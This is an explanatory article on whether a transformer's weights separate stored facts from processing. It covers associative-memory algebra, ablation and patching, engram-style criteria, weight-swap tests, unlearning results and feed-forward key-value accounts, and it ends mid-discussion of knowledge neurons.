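# Can stored knowledge be separated from computation in a neural network's weights?

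## What would it mean for some weights to be memory and others processing?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights on example data. After training, the network normally applies the same weights to every input. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, can name the capital of France, add two numbers and correct a sentence's grammar. It uses the same set of weights for all of these tasks. Some researchers want to delete or update a fact in a model, or build a small model that reasons well and looks its facts up elsewhere. They therefore want to know whether some weights store facts while others do the processing.

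A conventional computer separates processing from memory. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) describes how a processor computes and fetches the data it needs from memory with addresses. The same procedure can run on different data by reading from a different address, and the storage can grow. In a neural network, computation and memory are "mixed together in the network weights and neuron activity". Graves, Wayne and colleagues attached a separate memory to the network, which leaves open whether ordinary networks separate the two within their weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, without reserving one region for facts and another for operations. A separation might still arise, but it would have to be demonstrated.

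### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses an embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

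Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions through several parallel heads, each with four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn residual vectors into queries and keys, and the dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how strongly the first position reads from the second. The value matrix W_V extracts what the head carries over, and the output matrix W_O writes it into the residual stream at the reading position. Elhage and colleagues point out that these matrices always act in pairs. The product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, known as QK, governs which positions a head reads, and the product of W_O and W_V, known as OV, governs what it then writes.

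A head's QK and OV matrices are weights, but the attention pattern it produces for a particular text is an activation, which the network computes for that input and does not keep. The distinction matters because attention is itself a kind of lookup. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes this lookup in terms of pointers, addresses and payloads. The payload is in the residual stream of an earlier token and lasts only as long as the current input, whereas knowledge from training has to come from the weights.

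The feed-forward part (often called the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, usually to four times its length. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to length d.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual parameter counts. In a standard transformer layer, the attention matrices hold 4d² weights (d² each for queries, keys, values and outputs, across all heads) and the feed-forward matrices hold 8d², or two thirds of the layer. The embedding matrix adds d weights for every entry in the vocabulary, once for the whole model. With 48 layers, d = 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257, the layers hold about 1.47 billion weights and the embeddings 80 million, or 5% of the total. With 12 layers, d = 768 and the same vocabulary, the embeddings'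 share is about 31%, so in small models they are a serious candidate for where knowledge is stored.

Newer designs depart from these proportions. In some models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. With four query heads per set, the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives attention only 2.5d² weights per layer. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and use only some of them for any one token. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) counts (4 + 9E)d² weights per layer for E experts, so with eight experts, attention has about 5% of the layer's weights. These proportions affect how experiments should be interpreted. Deleting every feed-forward matrix from a standard model removes twice as many weights as deleting every attention matrix, so a greater loss of facts would not by itself show that the facts were stored in the feed-forward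 matrices.

### One matrix, two descriptions

An associative memory is a matrix or small network that returns a stored output vector, the value, when it receives the matching input vector, the key. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) names Kohonen's correlation matrix memory as one of the earliest formal versions. The matrix M starts at zero. To store a pair, one adds the outer product v kᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the value times the j-th number of the key. To recall, one multiplies M by a key. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) writes out what comes back, here with k for keys and v for values:

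M kⱼ = vⱼ ‖kⱼ‖² + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), with the sum over all i other than j.

The first term is the wanted value, scaled by the squared length of the key. The sum is crosstalk from the other stored pairs. If all keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the crosstalk vanishes and recall is exact. (How many pairs fit when the keys overlap is a matter for capacity theorems.)

Suppose we want to store two facts. The key (1, 0) should return (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) should return (-1, 0). The outer product for the first fact has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the outer product for the second has rows (0, -1) and (0, 0). Their sum has rows (0, -1) and (1, 0), and multiplying this sum by either key gives the right value.

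Multiplying the same matrix by an arbitrary vector (x, y) gives (-y, x), which is the original vector turned by 90 degrees. For example, (3, 4) becomes (-4, 3), though nobody stored that pair. The matrix is a table of two facts if the rest of the network only ever supplies (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is a rotation if the network supplies vectors in every direction. Whether its four numbers count as memory therefore depends on the range of inputs they serve as well as on their values.

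Whether an output is an error depends on whether the matrix is described as a table or a rotation. The input (0.6, 0.8) gives (-0.8, 0.6), which is correct for a rotation but a failed lookup for a table, because the input matches neither key and the output blends both stored values. The description also determines whether an edit succeeds. Changing the second fact so that (0, 1) returns (0, -1) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, -1). This is a clean edit to a table, since the first fact survives. But it breaks the rotation, because (3, 4) now goes to (0, -1) and only multiples of (1, 0) still come out right.

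*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a paper on editing image-generating networks, observes that any matrix can serve as an associative memory. So calling a matrix in a language model an associative memory tells us little unless we also know what inputs it receives.

The same ambiguity appears at larger scale. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) points out that a network can memorize the products of large numbers during training and retrieve them in one parallel step, without doing the sequential work of multiplication. This fails on inputs beyond the matrix's capacity. In a control experiment, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a model on randomly generated outputs, which it could only memorize because there was no rule to find. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the model reproduced 87.8% of the training sequences but had not improved on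 examples held out from training. Learning real addition and multiplication took far fewer passes, so the study infers that the model had found some method of calculating. That seems reasonable, although learning speed is indirect evidence and does not identify the weights involved.

### Three things called knowledge

"Knowledge" covers at least three abilities, which differ in the range of inputs they apply to. One is verbatim memorization, in which a model is given the opening words of a training passage and reproduces the rest word for word. This ability applies to a tiny range of inputs, perhaps a single phrase.

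Storing a fact demands more than storing a passage, because the model must be able to produce the fact when the prompt is reworded. If a model's weights hold the location of the Colosseum, the model should give it in response to "The Colosseum is in", the same prompt in Italian, and a question that describes the building without naming it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the English and Italian prompts as an example of inputs that differ in language but may rely on the same machinery for recall. Passages and facts of this sort are both parametric knowledge, meaning information that a model can produce from its weights without finding it in the prompt.

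A skill, such as addition or grammatical agreement, has to work on inputs that never occurred in training.

The border between memory and processing is not sharp. Elhage and colleagues observe that the embedding and unembedding matrices, with no layer in between, can represent the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack". This is closer to a memorized phrase than to a fact about a person, because a model that relied on this path alone would fail on "the forty-fourth president of the United States". A test with only one wording could not distinguish the two. Recalling a fact also takes some processing. "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" require different answers about the same building, so the network has to select the attribute as well as supply it.

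### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation, one of two experimental methods that recur throughout this research, means removing part of a network to see what fails. An experimenter can zero weights, such as all the matrices of one head, or overwrite the head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Ablation's weakness is that it disturbs everything the part does. In the Colosseum prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, the activations also carry the information that the text is English and that it states a location. Damage to any of this information could spoil the answer.

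Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with one from another run (or, in some variants, from another layer). In their example the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the outputs of its feed-forward layers.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one feed-forward layer with the saved one.
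3. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of the normal run.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

A shift towards "Paris" means that the replaced activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Everything the two prompts share stays constant, so the experiment does not detect it.

Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the original ones were necessary. The two tests can give very different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Something similar happens in some real models, which have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which this compensation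 made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, leaving only 0.3 visible.

Patching is also a limited way to locate stored knowledge, because it acts on activations, and the activation at layer 20 depends on everything that layers 1 to 19 have written. A strong effect at layer 20 shows that the information passes through that layer, but not that its weights supplied the information.

### Is there a division to find?

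One position is that the division is real and experiments can locate it. This requires some group of parameters (a type of matrix, a layer, a head, or a set of directions within matrices) whose removal takes away facts but leaves skills largely intact. The separation need not be as complete as that between a computer's processor and its disk. Such groups are plausible because a fact about one building is useful for very few inputs and a rule of grammar for a great many, so training might well handle them differently.

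Single weights are poor candidates for the labels "memory" and "processing". Elhage and colleagues show that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes the individual weights but not the model's behaviour. The type of matrix may not determine the label either, because attention weights did both jobs in the toy transformers they studied, which had no feed-forward layers. The one-layer models amounted to look-up tables of three-token patterns. In the two-layer models, heads in the second layer could build on the output of the first, and the result was "much more like a computer program running an algorithm".

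The opposing position is that memory is spread over all the parameters. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) borrow a definition from neuropsychology, in which memory is "a neural update caused by an input" and learning is the process of acquiring useful memory. Training changes the weights in response to inputs, so by this definition every such change is memory, wherever in the network it occurs. They reject the older picture of memory as a separate block, citing brain research that finds memory distributed over many regions.

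There is algebra behind the definition too. When a linear layer with weights W receives the training input x, one step of gradient descent (the basic training method) changes the weights to

W − η u xᵀ,

where η is a small step size and u measures how the model's error changes with the layer's output. The added term is an outer product with x as the key and −ηu as the value, which is the same form as the writing rule for Kohonen's memory. After training by this method, W equals its starting value plus a long sum of such terms. One complication is that each u depends on the weights at that moment, so the layer partly generates the values that it stores. The argument applies to query and key matrices as much as to feed-forward ones.

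The algebra is correct, and it rules out finding trained weights that don't depend on past inputs. But the definition is about how weights are formed, while the proposed division between memory and processing is about what they do after training. A network could learn the rotation matrix above from thousands of examples, each adding its own outer product. The sum would still be a rotation, and nobody could recover a single example from it. The definition would count this matrix as memory even though its function is processing. Behrouz and colleagues themselves distinguish layers by function in their introduction, where they place the knowledge from pre-training in the feed-forward layers and call those layers long-term memory.

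No experiment could contradict the definition, so it cannot predict what happens when someone deletes a group of weights. An empirical version of the distributed view would predict that no deletion can remove facts without damaging skills, or the reverse, because both depend so heavily on the same weights. That may be true of some models, or of some kinds of fact.

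## What test would show that a group of weights stores knowledge?

Suppose a researcher deletes some weights, and the model can no longer recall a set of facts but still writes grammatical English. This would count against the distributed view of memory, but it would not show that the deleted weights stored the facts. Recall depends on several parts of the network, and damage to any of them can make it fail. A model with damaged query matrices might fail to state that the Colosseum is in Rome because it no longer processes the word "Colosseum". Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for memories in brain tissue, and they ask for several kinds of evidence at once.

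### Four criteria from brain research

The zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in the early 20th century for the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* lists three kinds of evidence that a process underlies a phenomenon: the two occur together (correlation), interrupting the process stops the phenomenon (necessity), and producing the process artificially produces the phenomenon (sufficiency). *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* adds that engram cells must be a small subset that one particular memory activates.

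Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, carry these ideas over to artificial networks as four criteria. Applied to a group of weights and the location of the Colosseum, they are roughly as follows:

- Specificity: changing the group alters this piece of knowledge and leaves other facts and skills alone.
- Reactivation: the group reproduces the internal activations that the trained network has when it reads about the Colosseum.
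- Sufficiency: a model that never learned the fact can state it after receiving the group.
- Necessity: a model that knew the fact can no longer state it after losing the group.

Reactivation is the weakest of the four when applied to weights. In a brain, it means that cells active during learning fire again at recall. *Defective memory engram reactivation underlies impaired fear memory recall* reports that roughly 10–40% of them do. In a standard transformer, all the weights take part in every recall, and in everything else the model does. Even in brains, activity is poor evidence of storage. *The search for a hippocampal engram* describes hypothetical neurons that respond to photos of your mother and, after a phone call, also to photos of a red sports car. The new response shows that something has linked the two, but the change may have happened in cells upstream.

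Necessity tests have a different weakness, since their results can depend on how the experimenter damages the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports two knock-out experiments on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open language model. Severing selected attention layers produced a drop of 8%, against 84% for feed-forward layers. But when the experimenters blocked layers in turn, the early attention layers also mattered a great deal, and the study concludes that Qwen stores a substantial portion of its factual associations there. Both experiments test which layers the model needs for recall, but neither can distinguish a layer that stores a fact from one that retrieves it.

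The four criteria also fail to distinguish a skill from a stored fact. If a group of weights did addition, removing it would stop the model from adding, transplanting it might let another model add, and other abilities could be unaffected. Meeting the criteria therefore shows that the weights cause a behaviour, but not that the behaviour is recall.

### The swap test

The swap test keeps the skill the same and changes only the facts. An experimenter trains a model on one set of facts, saves the weights, and then trains the model further on a second set in the same format. For example, an invented person might be born in Oslo in set 1 and in Lima in set 2. If G is the group of weights under investigation and R is all the remaining weights, the first training produces G1 and R1, and the second produces G2 and R2. The experimenter then builds two hybrids, G1 with R2 and G2 with R1, and tests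 each on both sets without further training.

In both sets, the model does the same job of reading the question, finding the name and producing a city. If G does only this job, exchanging it should make little difference to which city the model names, but if G holds the facts, the answers should change with it.

| G1 with R2 recalls | G2 with R1 recalls | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Set 2 | The facts follow G, and R can serve either set. |
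| Set 2 | Set 1 | The facts follow R, and G can serve either set. |
| Some of both sets | Some of both sets | G and R each hold some of the facts, or each hold copies. |
| Set 1 | Neither set | G holds at least part of set 1. Recall of set 2 depends on something R learned in the second training, which could be facts or a new way of reading G. |
| Neither set | Neither set | Nothing about location. The facts may need both parts, or the parts may no longer fit together. |

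Each hybrid provides evidence on two of the criteria. If G1 with R2 gains set 1, then G1 was sufficient to supply those facts to a model that had lost them. If the same hybrid loses set 2, then G2 was necessary for recalling it. An experimenter therefore has to score both hybrids on both sets, which makes four measurements. (Researchers who study fine-tuning do something similar when they graft fine-tuned weights into the original model.)

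A strong claim that a group of weights stores knowledge requires the result in the first row of the table, with recall close to that of the unmixed models in both directions, and evidence that general skills survive the exchange. Anything less supports only a weaker claim, such as that the group holds some of the facts or that recall passes through it.

### Old feed-forward weights with new attention weights

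Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ran part of this test on small transformers. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and trained models to predict each bit from the preceding ones. Because the bits were random, there was no rule to learn, and a model could beat 50% accuracy on average only by memorizing. The k-th sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k. In 40,000 training steps of 256 sequences each, the most frequent sequence appears about 850,000 times and the 10,000th about 85 times.

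For the swap, Nguyen and colleagues used a model with one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. After 40,000 training steps, they saved the weights, replaced all the sequences with new random ones, and trained for another 40,000 steps. The final model had high accuracy on the new sequences and had forgotten the old ones. They then joined the old feed-forward weights to the new attention weights and tested the hybrid on the old sequences, and recall recovered to above chance.

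It is hard to tell how far above chance the hybrid scored, because the paper plots its accuracy by model size and sequence rank but gives no percentage in the text. "Above chance" could mean 55% or 90%, and a sequence counted as memorized at 90%. The exact figure matters because a shortfall from the original model's accuracy has two possible explanations. The old attention weights may have stored some of the old sequences, or the new attention weights may have changed so that their outputs no longer match the inputs the old feed-forward weights were trained on.

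The paper does not report the reverse swap, which would combine the old attention weights with the new feed-forward weights. Testing that hybrid on the old sequences would show whether the old attention weights held any of them. Testing it on the new sequences would show whether sequences transfer with the feed-forward weights in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues also tested their own hybrid only on the old sequences, so it is unclear whether it had lost the new ones, as it should have if only the new feed-forward weights stored them. The experiment therefore provides one of the four measurements, which supports the conclusion that the feed-forward weights held at least part of the old sequences but does not show how much the attention weights held.

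Nguyen and colleagues also copied the model at regular intervals during training, froze each copy's attention weights, and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies learned these sequences better when the original model had trained for longer. Frozen weights cannot change, so the feed-forward weights must have stored whatever the copies learned. In another experiment, models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training never learned the sequences. Attention can therefore be necessary for memorization even if it stores none of the sequences, so ablating it would have revealed little about where they are stored.

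The experiment tested only verbatim memorization, so it does not show where a model keeps facts that it can recall from a reworded question.

A cleaner result comes from one-layer transformers built for the purpose. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) computed feed-forward weights that store a chosen list of facts and got a transformer to use them. They then replaced the whole feed-forward network with one that stored different facts. Without further training, the model gave the new facts accurately, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a near-perfect score for a later version of this replacement, while established editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts. These results show that the test can come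 out clearly positive when feed-forward weights hold the facts, but not where a language model with ordinary training stores its own.

### A formula that isolates a memory trace

Kwon and colleagues turn the four criteria into a formula that extracts the trace of a chosen concept from each weight matrix. They use the recognition of cats as an example. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes. The cat images are the target set, and the images in the other nine classes are the reference set. For a layer with trained weights W, the trace is

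W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†.

The columns of X⁺ are the layer's input vectors for cat images. Σ⁺ is X⁺ times its transpose, which measures how strongly cat images excite each direction in the layer's input. Σ⁻ is the same quantity for the reference images. The dagger denotes a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions that inputs reach and ignores the rest.

The part to the right of W acts as a filter. Suppose there are two input directions that do not interact, and that cats account for 9 units of squared activity in the first and 1 in the second, while the other images account for 1 and 9. The filter passes 90% of the first direction and 10% of the second, so W⁺ consists mostly of the weights that act on the first. Subtracting W⁺ from W removes most of the layer's response to cats.

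The formula comes from a least-squares problem. W⁺ should respond to target inputs as the trained layer does, and it should give zero for reference inputs. In the derivation, sufficiency requires that adding W⁺ to the starting weights W₀ reproduces the trained response to the targets. Necessity requires that subtracting W⁺ from W restores the original response. Within a single layer, both reduce to the same equation,

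W⁺X⁺ = (W − W₀)X⁺,

so they are not independent tests there. In a complete network they can give different results, since another layer may hold a copy of what the experimenter removed.

The removal works well on images. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, subtracting the trace of one class removed the network's ability to recognize that class and left its ability to recognize the other nine largely intact. Kwon and colleagues compared the edited network with one retrained without the class, on a scale where 1 means the same accuracy. Their method scored 0.984 after they tuned its strength, and the best of six other methods scored 0.956. On a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy on closely related classes, such as maple and oak trees, fell by 0.80 percentage points on average, while accuracy on unrelated classes hardly fell.

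However, the formula cannot distinguish memory from processing, because it can be run on any matrix and any division of the inputs. The rotation matrix from the earlier two-fact example has rows (0, -1) and (1, 0). If the target inputs are multiples of (1, 0) and the reference inputs are multiples of (0, 1), the formula gives a trace with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Subtracting this trace removes the response to (1, 0) and leaves the response to (0, 1) unchanged. The result is perfect by the method's standards, and the trace is identical to the outer product for the first fact, yet the matrix may be a rotation that stores no facts. A matrix of random numbers would also have a trace, because the formula multiplies W, whatever it contains, by a filter that depends only on the inputs.

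The formula also doesn't separate out processing that the classes share. If the ten classes together cover all the training images, their traces add up to W, except in directions that no training image reaches. Subtracting all ten traces from W therefore leaves a layer that outputs zero for every training image. An edge detector used for all ten classes would be divided among their traces.

Recognizing cats is a skill, since it has to work on new photographs. The method removed this skill, and it also removes facts from language models, so its success doesn't show whether it removed a fact or a skill. The method measures how much the directions excited by inputs for one concept differ from those excited by inputs for others. That difference is useful for deletion, and both facts and skills can have it.

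### What the formula found in a language model

The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about 1.2 billion weights, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all of the data and then tried to make it forget a tenth of it. Their measure of exact memorization is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for a model that never trained on the forgotten part. The best version of the method lowered it to 0.028. Utility, which covers the retained data, general knowledge and fluency, stayed at 0.926. Dedicated unlearning methods that train the model step by step did better overall (0.955 for the best, against 0.818) but required roughly 30 times as much computation.

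The traces were largest, in relative terms, in the query, key and gate matrices. The gate matrix is part of the feed-forward layers in newer transformers, and its output controls how much of each hidden entry gets through. To test whether this concentration mattered, Kwon and colleagues edited different kinds of matrix separately.

| Matrices edited | Exact memorization (lower is better) | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
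|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.819 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.076 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.819 |
| Query and key | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.510 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.505 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

They conclude that the query, key and gate matrices are "precisely where the target memory resides". The results don't quite support this. Editing everything except those matrices still halved exact memorization, with almost no loss of utility. Editing only the query and key matrices was slightly worse at removing exact memorization and damaged utility much more. The first edit's overall score is so low because it is a harmonic mean, which one low component can drag down, and the score for privacy (how hard it is to tell from the model's behaviour that it once trained on the forgotten texts) was 0.099.

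The version of the method that produced the best results also edited some matrices more strongly than others. The strength of each edit increased with the relative size of the trace, so the query, key and gate matrices received the strongest edits. This relative size is hard to interpret. In a Llama layer, the query, key and value matrices all receive the same input vector, so the formula applies the same filter to each. A larger trace in the query matrix means that more of its weights act on directions in which the forgotten texts are prominent. The matrix may store something about the fictitious authors, or it may help the model find their names. Query, key and gate matrices all select what the layer reads or passes on, so disabling one can block a fact that is stored elsewhere.

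The choice of starting weights adds to the difficulty. The derivation uses the change that training made, W − W₀, but Kwon and colleagues set W₀ to zero, arguing that random starting weights contain no useful structure. This is defensible for a classifier trained from scratch, but Llama was pre-trained before it was trained on the fictitious authors. Setting W₀ to zero therefore treats everything the layer learned in pre-training as part of the memory. The edit then suppresses the layer's whole response to the target texts, including whatever the model uses to process the English in them.

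The alternative is to set W₀ to the pre-trained weights, so that only the effect of fine-tuning remains. When Kwon and colleagues tried this by direct substitution, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They attribute the failure to the way an edit to one layer changes the inputs to the next. A proper solution would have to work through the layers in sequence, which they judged too computationally demanding. The failure is therefore not evidence that the facts lay outside the fine-tuning changes. However, the version that works cannot distinguish what fine-tuning added from what was there before. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their traces as functional parts of the trained network and not as a reconstruction of what learning did.

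### Knowledge that a text could replace

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Memory³*, ask which parts of a model's knowledge could be moved out of its weights and supplied by text instead. They define a piece of knowledge as a relation between input and output, together with the circuit that produces it, a path through particular attention heads and feed-forward neurons. They include the circuit because a correct output alone does not show whether the model calculated it or looked it up.

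A piece of knowledge is "separable" if some other model M lacks it and some text can supply it. M lacks the knowledge if, on any text that calls for it, M gives at least one of the required tokens a probability of no more than, say, 1/2. A text supplies the knowledge if, with that text in front of the prompt, M gives every required token a probability of at least 0.9. For example, a model that had forgotten the capital of China could still answer if the prompt began with a sentence stating that the capital is Beijing.

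Yang and colleagues distinguish specific knowledge, where the output is always the same or nearly so, from abstract knowledge, where it varies with the input. "Beijing" is specific. The ability to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed it is abstract, because the copied text could be anything. They argue that all specific knowledge is separable. Their informal proof is that a model that has forgotten a fact can still produce it by copying it from an example in the prompt. They do not claim that only specific knowledge is separable. Some abstract knowledge might be too, if a description or a few examples in the prompt were enough to teach it.

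Unlike the four criteria, this definition gives a reason to treat facts and skills differently. A sentence can supply the answer to one multiplication, but supplying arithmetic in general would take either an enormous table or a text from which the model could learn the method. The definition also depends on copying, because the text is useful only to a model that has kept the skill of using it.

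The definition doesn't identify which weights are involved, though, because it requires only that a suitable model M exists, and M may differ from the original in every weight. A fact spread evenly over the whole network could still be separable if retraining could produce a model without it. Yang and colleagues considered defining a circuit by the smallest set of weights that causes it, but decided against this partly because one neuron or attention head can serve several functions, which makes such sets hard to identify. Showing that a fact is separable therefore can't replace the test of exchanging weights.

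### What can distort the result

An exchange of weights can mislead even when the experimenter runs it in both directions, partly because the result depends on the size of G. If G contains nine tenths of the weights, the facts will very likely follow it, and if G is the whole network, they certainly will. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this problem. The study trained copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to memorize inserted passages, with either the feed-forward or the attention weights frozen. With attention frozen and a passage recurring once in every 10,000 examples, the model memorized about 40 tokens on average, or 80% of what it memorized with no weights frozen. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization. But those layers held 35% of the model's weights and attention held 17%,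 so the feed-forward-only model had about twice as many weights to train as the attention-only model.

A fair comparison needs groups of equal size, or an equal number of randomly selected weights from outside G. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares networks with equal parameter counts, and *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found that small models could replace feed-forward parameters with attention parameters and still recall the same facts. Experiments that freeze part of a network show only what the remaining weights can learn to store when trained alone, and an ordinary model may divide the storage differently. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), feed-forward layers did much of the memorizing in models with random attention patterns, but standard transformers, which also learn their attention,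 memorized more.

Redundancy can make a swap misleading, as it does with patching. If two groups each hold a copy of a fact, the hybrid may contain both the old answer and the new one. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested for redundancy in image classifiers whose training data included wrongly labelled examples, whose labels a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. The experimenters reset one layer to its starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled examples alone, with the other layers frozen. If the network still reproduced the wrong labels, the layer was redundant for memorizing them. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive, because retraining can reach many solutions and only some work with the memories held in other layers. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which applied layer retraining and layer swapping to language classifiers,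 gives the same warning.

The parts of a network also adapt to one another during training. Two models that start from different random weights may represent "Colosseum" by quite different vectors, so feed-forward weights from one would receive meaningless keys from the other. The facts would still be in the transplanted weights, but the hybrid could not retrieve them. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this risk by continuing to train the same model on the second set of sequences.

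The fit can also fail in subtler ways. Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer, froze it, and attached feed-forward networks of different widths that already stored a set of facts. They define each fact's margin as the score of the right answer minus the score of a competing one. If the margin is positive, the network stores the fact in the sense that an exact key retrieves it. But the complete model performed poorly until the smallest margin was well above zero, because the attention layer delivered slightly inaccurate keys. A failed swap may therefore reflect a small margin rather than missing facts. One way to measure this effect is to make a control hybrid from two models that can both recall set 1, for example by giving one of them extra training on the same facts. Any recall the control loses is due to poor fit, since both original models could recall the facts.

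The remaining confound is that different weights can carry out the same function. For example, an attention head's value and output matrices could be single numbers, 2 and 3 in one model and 6 and 1 in another. Both heads multiply their input by 6. If an experimenter moves only the second model's value weight into the first, the head multiplies its input by 6 × 3 = 18, which is wrong for both models. The swap appears to show that the value weight held something important about the second model, even though the two original heads were equivalent.

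The same is true of full-sized matrices, because

W_O W_V = (W_O M⁻¹)(M W_V)

for any invertible matrix M of the right size. Dugan and colleagues use a related rewriting for feed-forward layers, where a change to the embeddings of the answers and a compensating change to the layer's output matrix leave the stored facts as they were. An experimenter who wants to know whether a head stores knowledge should therefore exchange its value and output matrices together. Measuring which matrix changed most during training does not avoid the problem: multiplying W_V by ten and dividing W_O by ten would register as a large change in both, and the head would do exactly what it did before.

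## Do feed-forward layers store the facts?

The most common view is that a transformer stores its facts in its feed-forward layers. Between December 2020 and February 2022, researchers described these layers as collections of keys and values, traced single facts to a few neurons, and rewrote facts by changing one matrix. From 2023 on, others questioned whether successfully rewriting a fact shows where it was originally stored.

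### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Here x is the input vector at one position, K is the layer's first matrix, V is its second, and f is the nonlinear function between them. In their model, f sets negative numbers to zero. If kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th rows of K and V, the same formula reads

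FF(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

A feed-forward layer takes the dot product of its input with each key kᵢ, and the result mᵢ determines how much of the value vᵢ is added to the residual stream. These keys and values are weights, unlike the keys and values in attention, which the network computes anew for each text. Each key-value pair is a neuron, and mᵢ is its activation.

Any feed-forward network of this shape fits the formula, so fitting it is not evidence of memory. Geva and colleagues therefore examined what the pairs respond to. They took a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles, and sampled 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings from the training data that produced the highest activation. They asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in at least three of the 25.

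The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, the patterns covered 65–80% of the retrieved texts. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more patterns concerned meaning. For example, one key responded to texts about television shows, and another to texts that ended in a time range.

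To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output embedding matrix to get a ranking of possible next tokens. They then compared the top token with the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two hardly ever matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, about 9,000 times the rate expected from guessing tokens at random. Some pairs in the upper layers therefore link a pattern to its likely continuation, but for more than 96% of them, the value's top token did not match.

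A single pair also usually does not determine what a layer predicts. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every pair in it.

The patterns in this study are much broader than individual facts. A key that responds to television shows applies to thousands of texts, and the results don't link any key-value pair to a single fact, such as the location of one building. The study is good evidence that feed-forward layers detect recurring patterns and promote certain continuations. A model could use this mechanism to recall facts, but it could equally use it to follow grammar.

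### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they calculated the score

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα,

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps and added up the effects on the probability of "Dublin".

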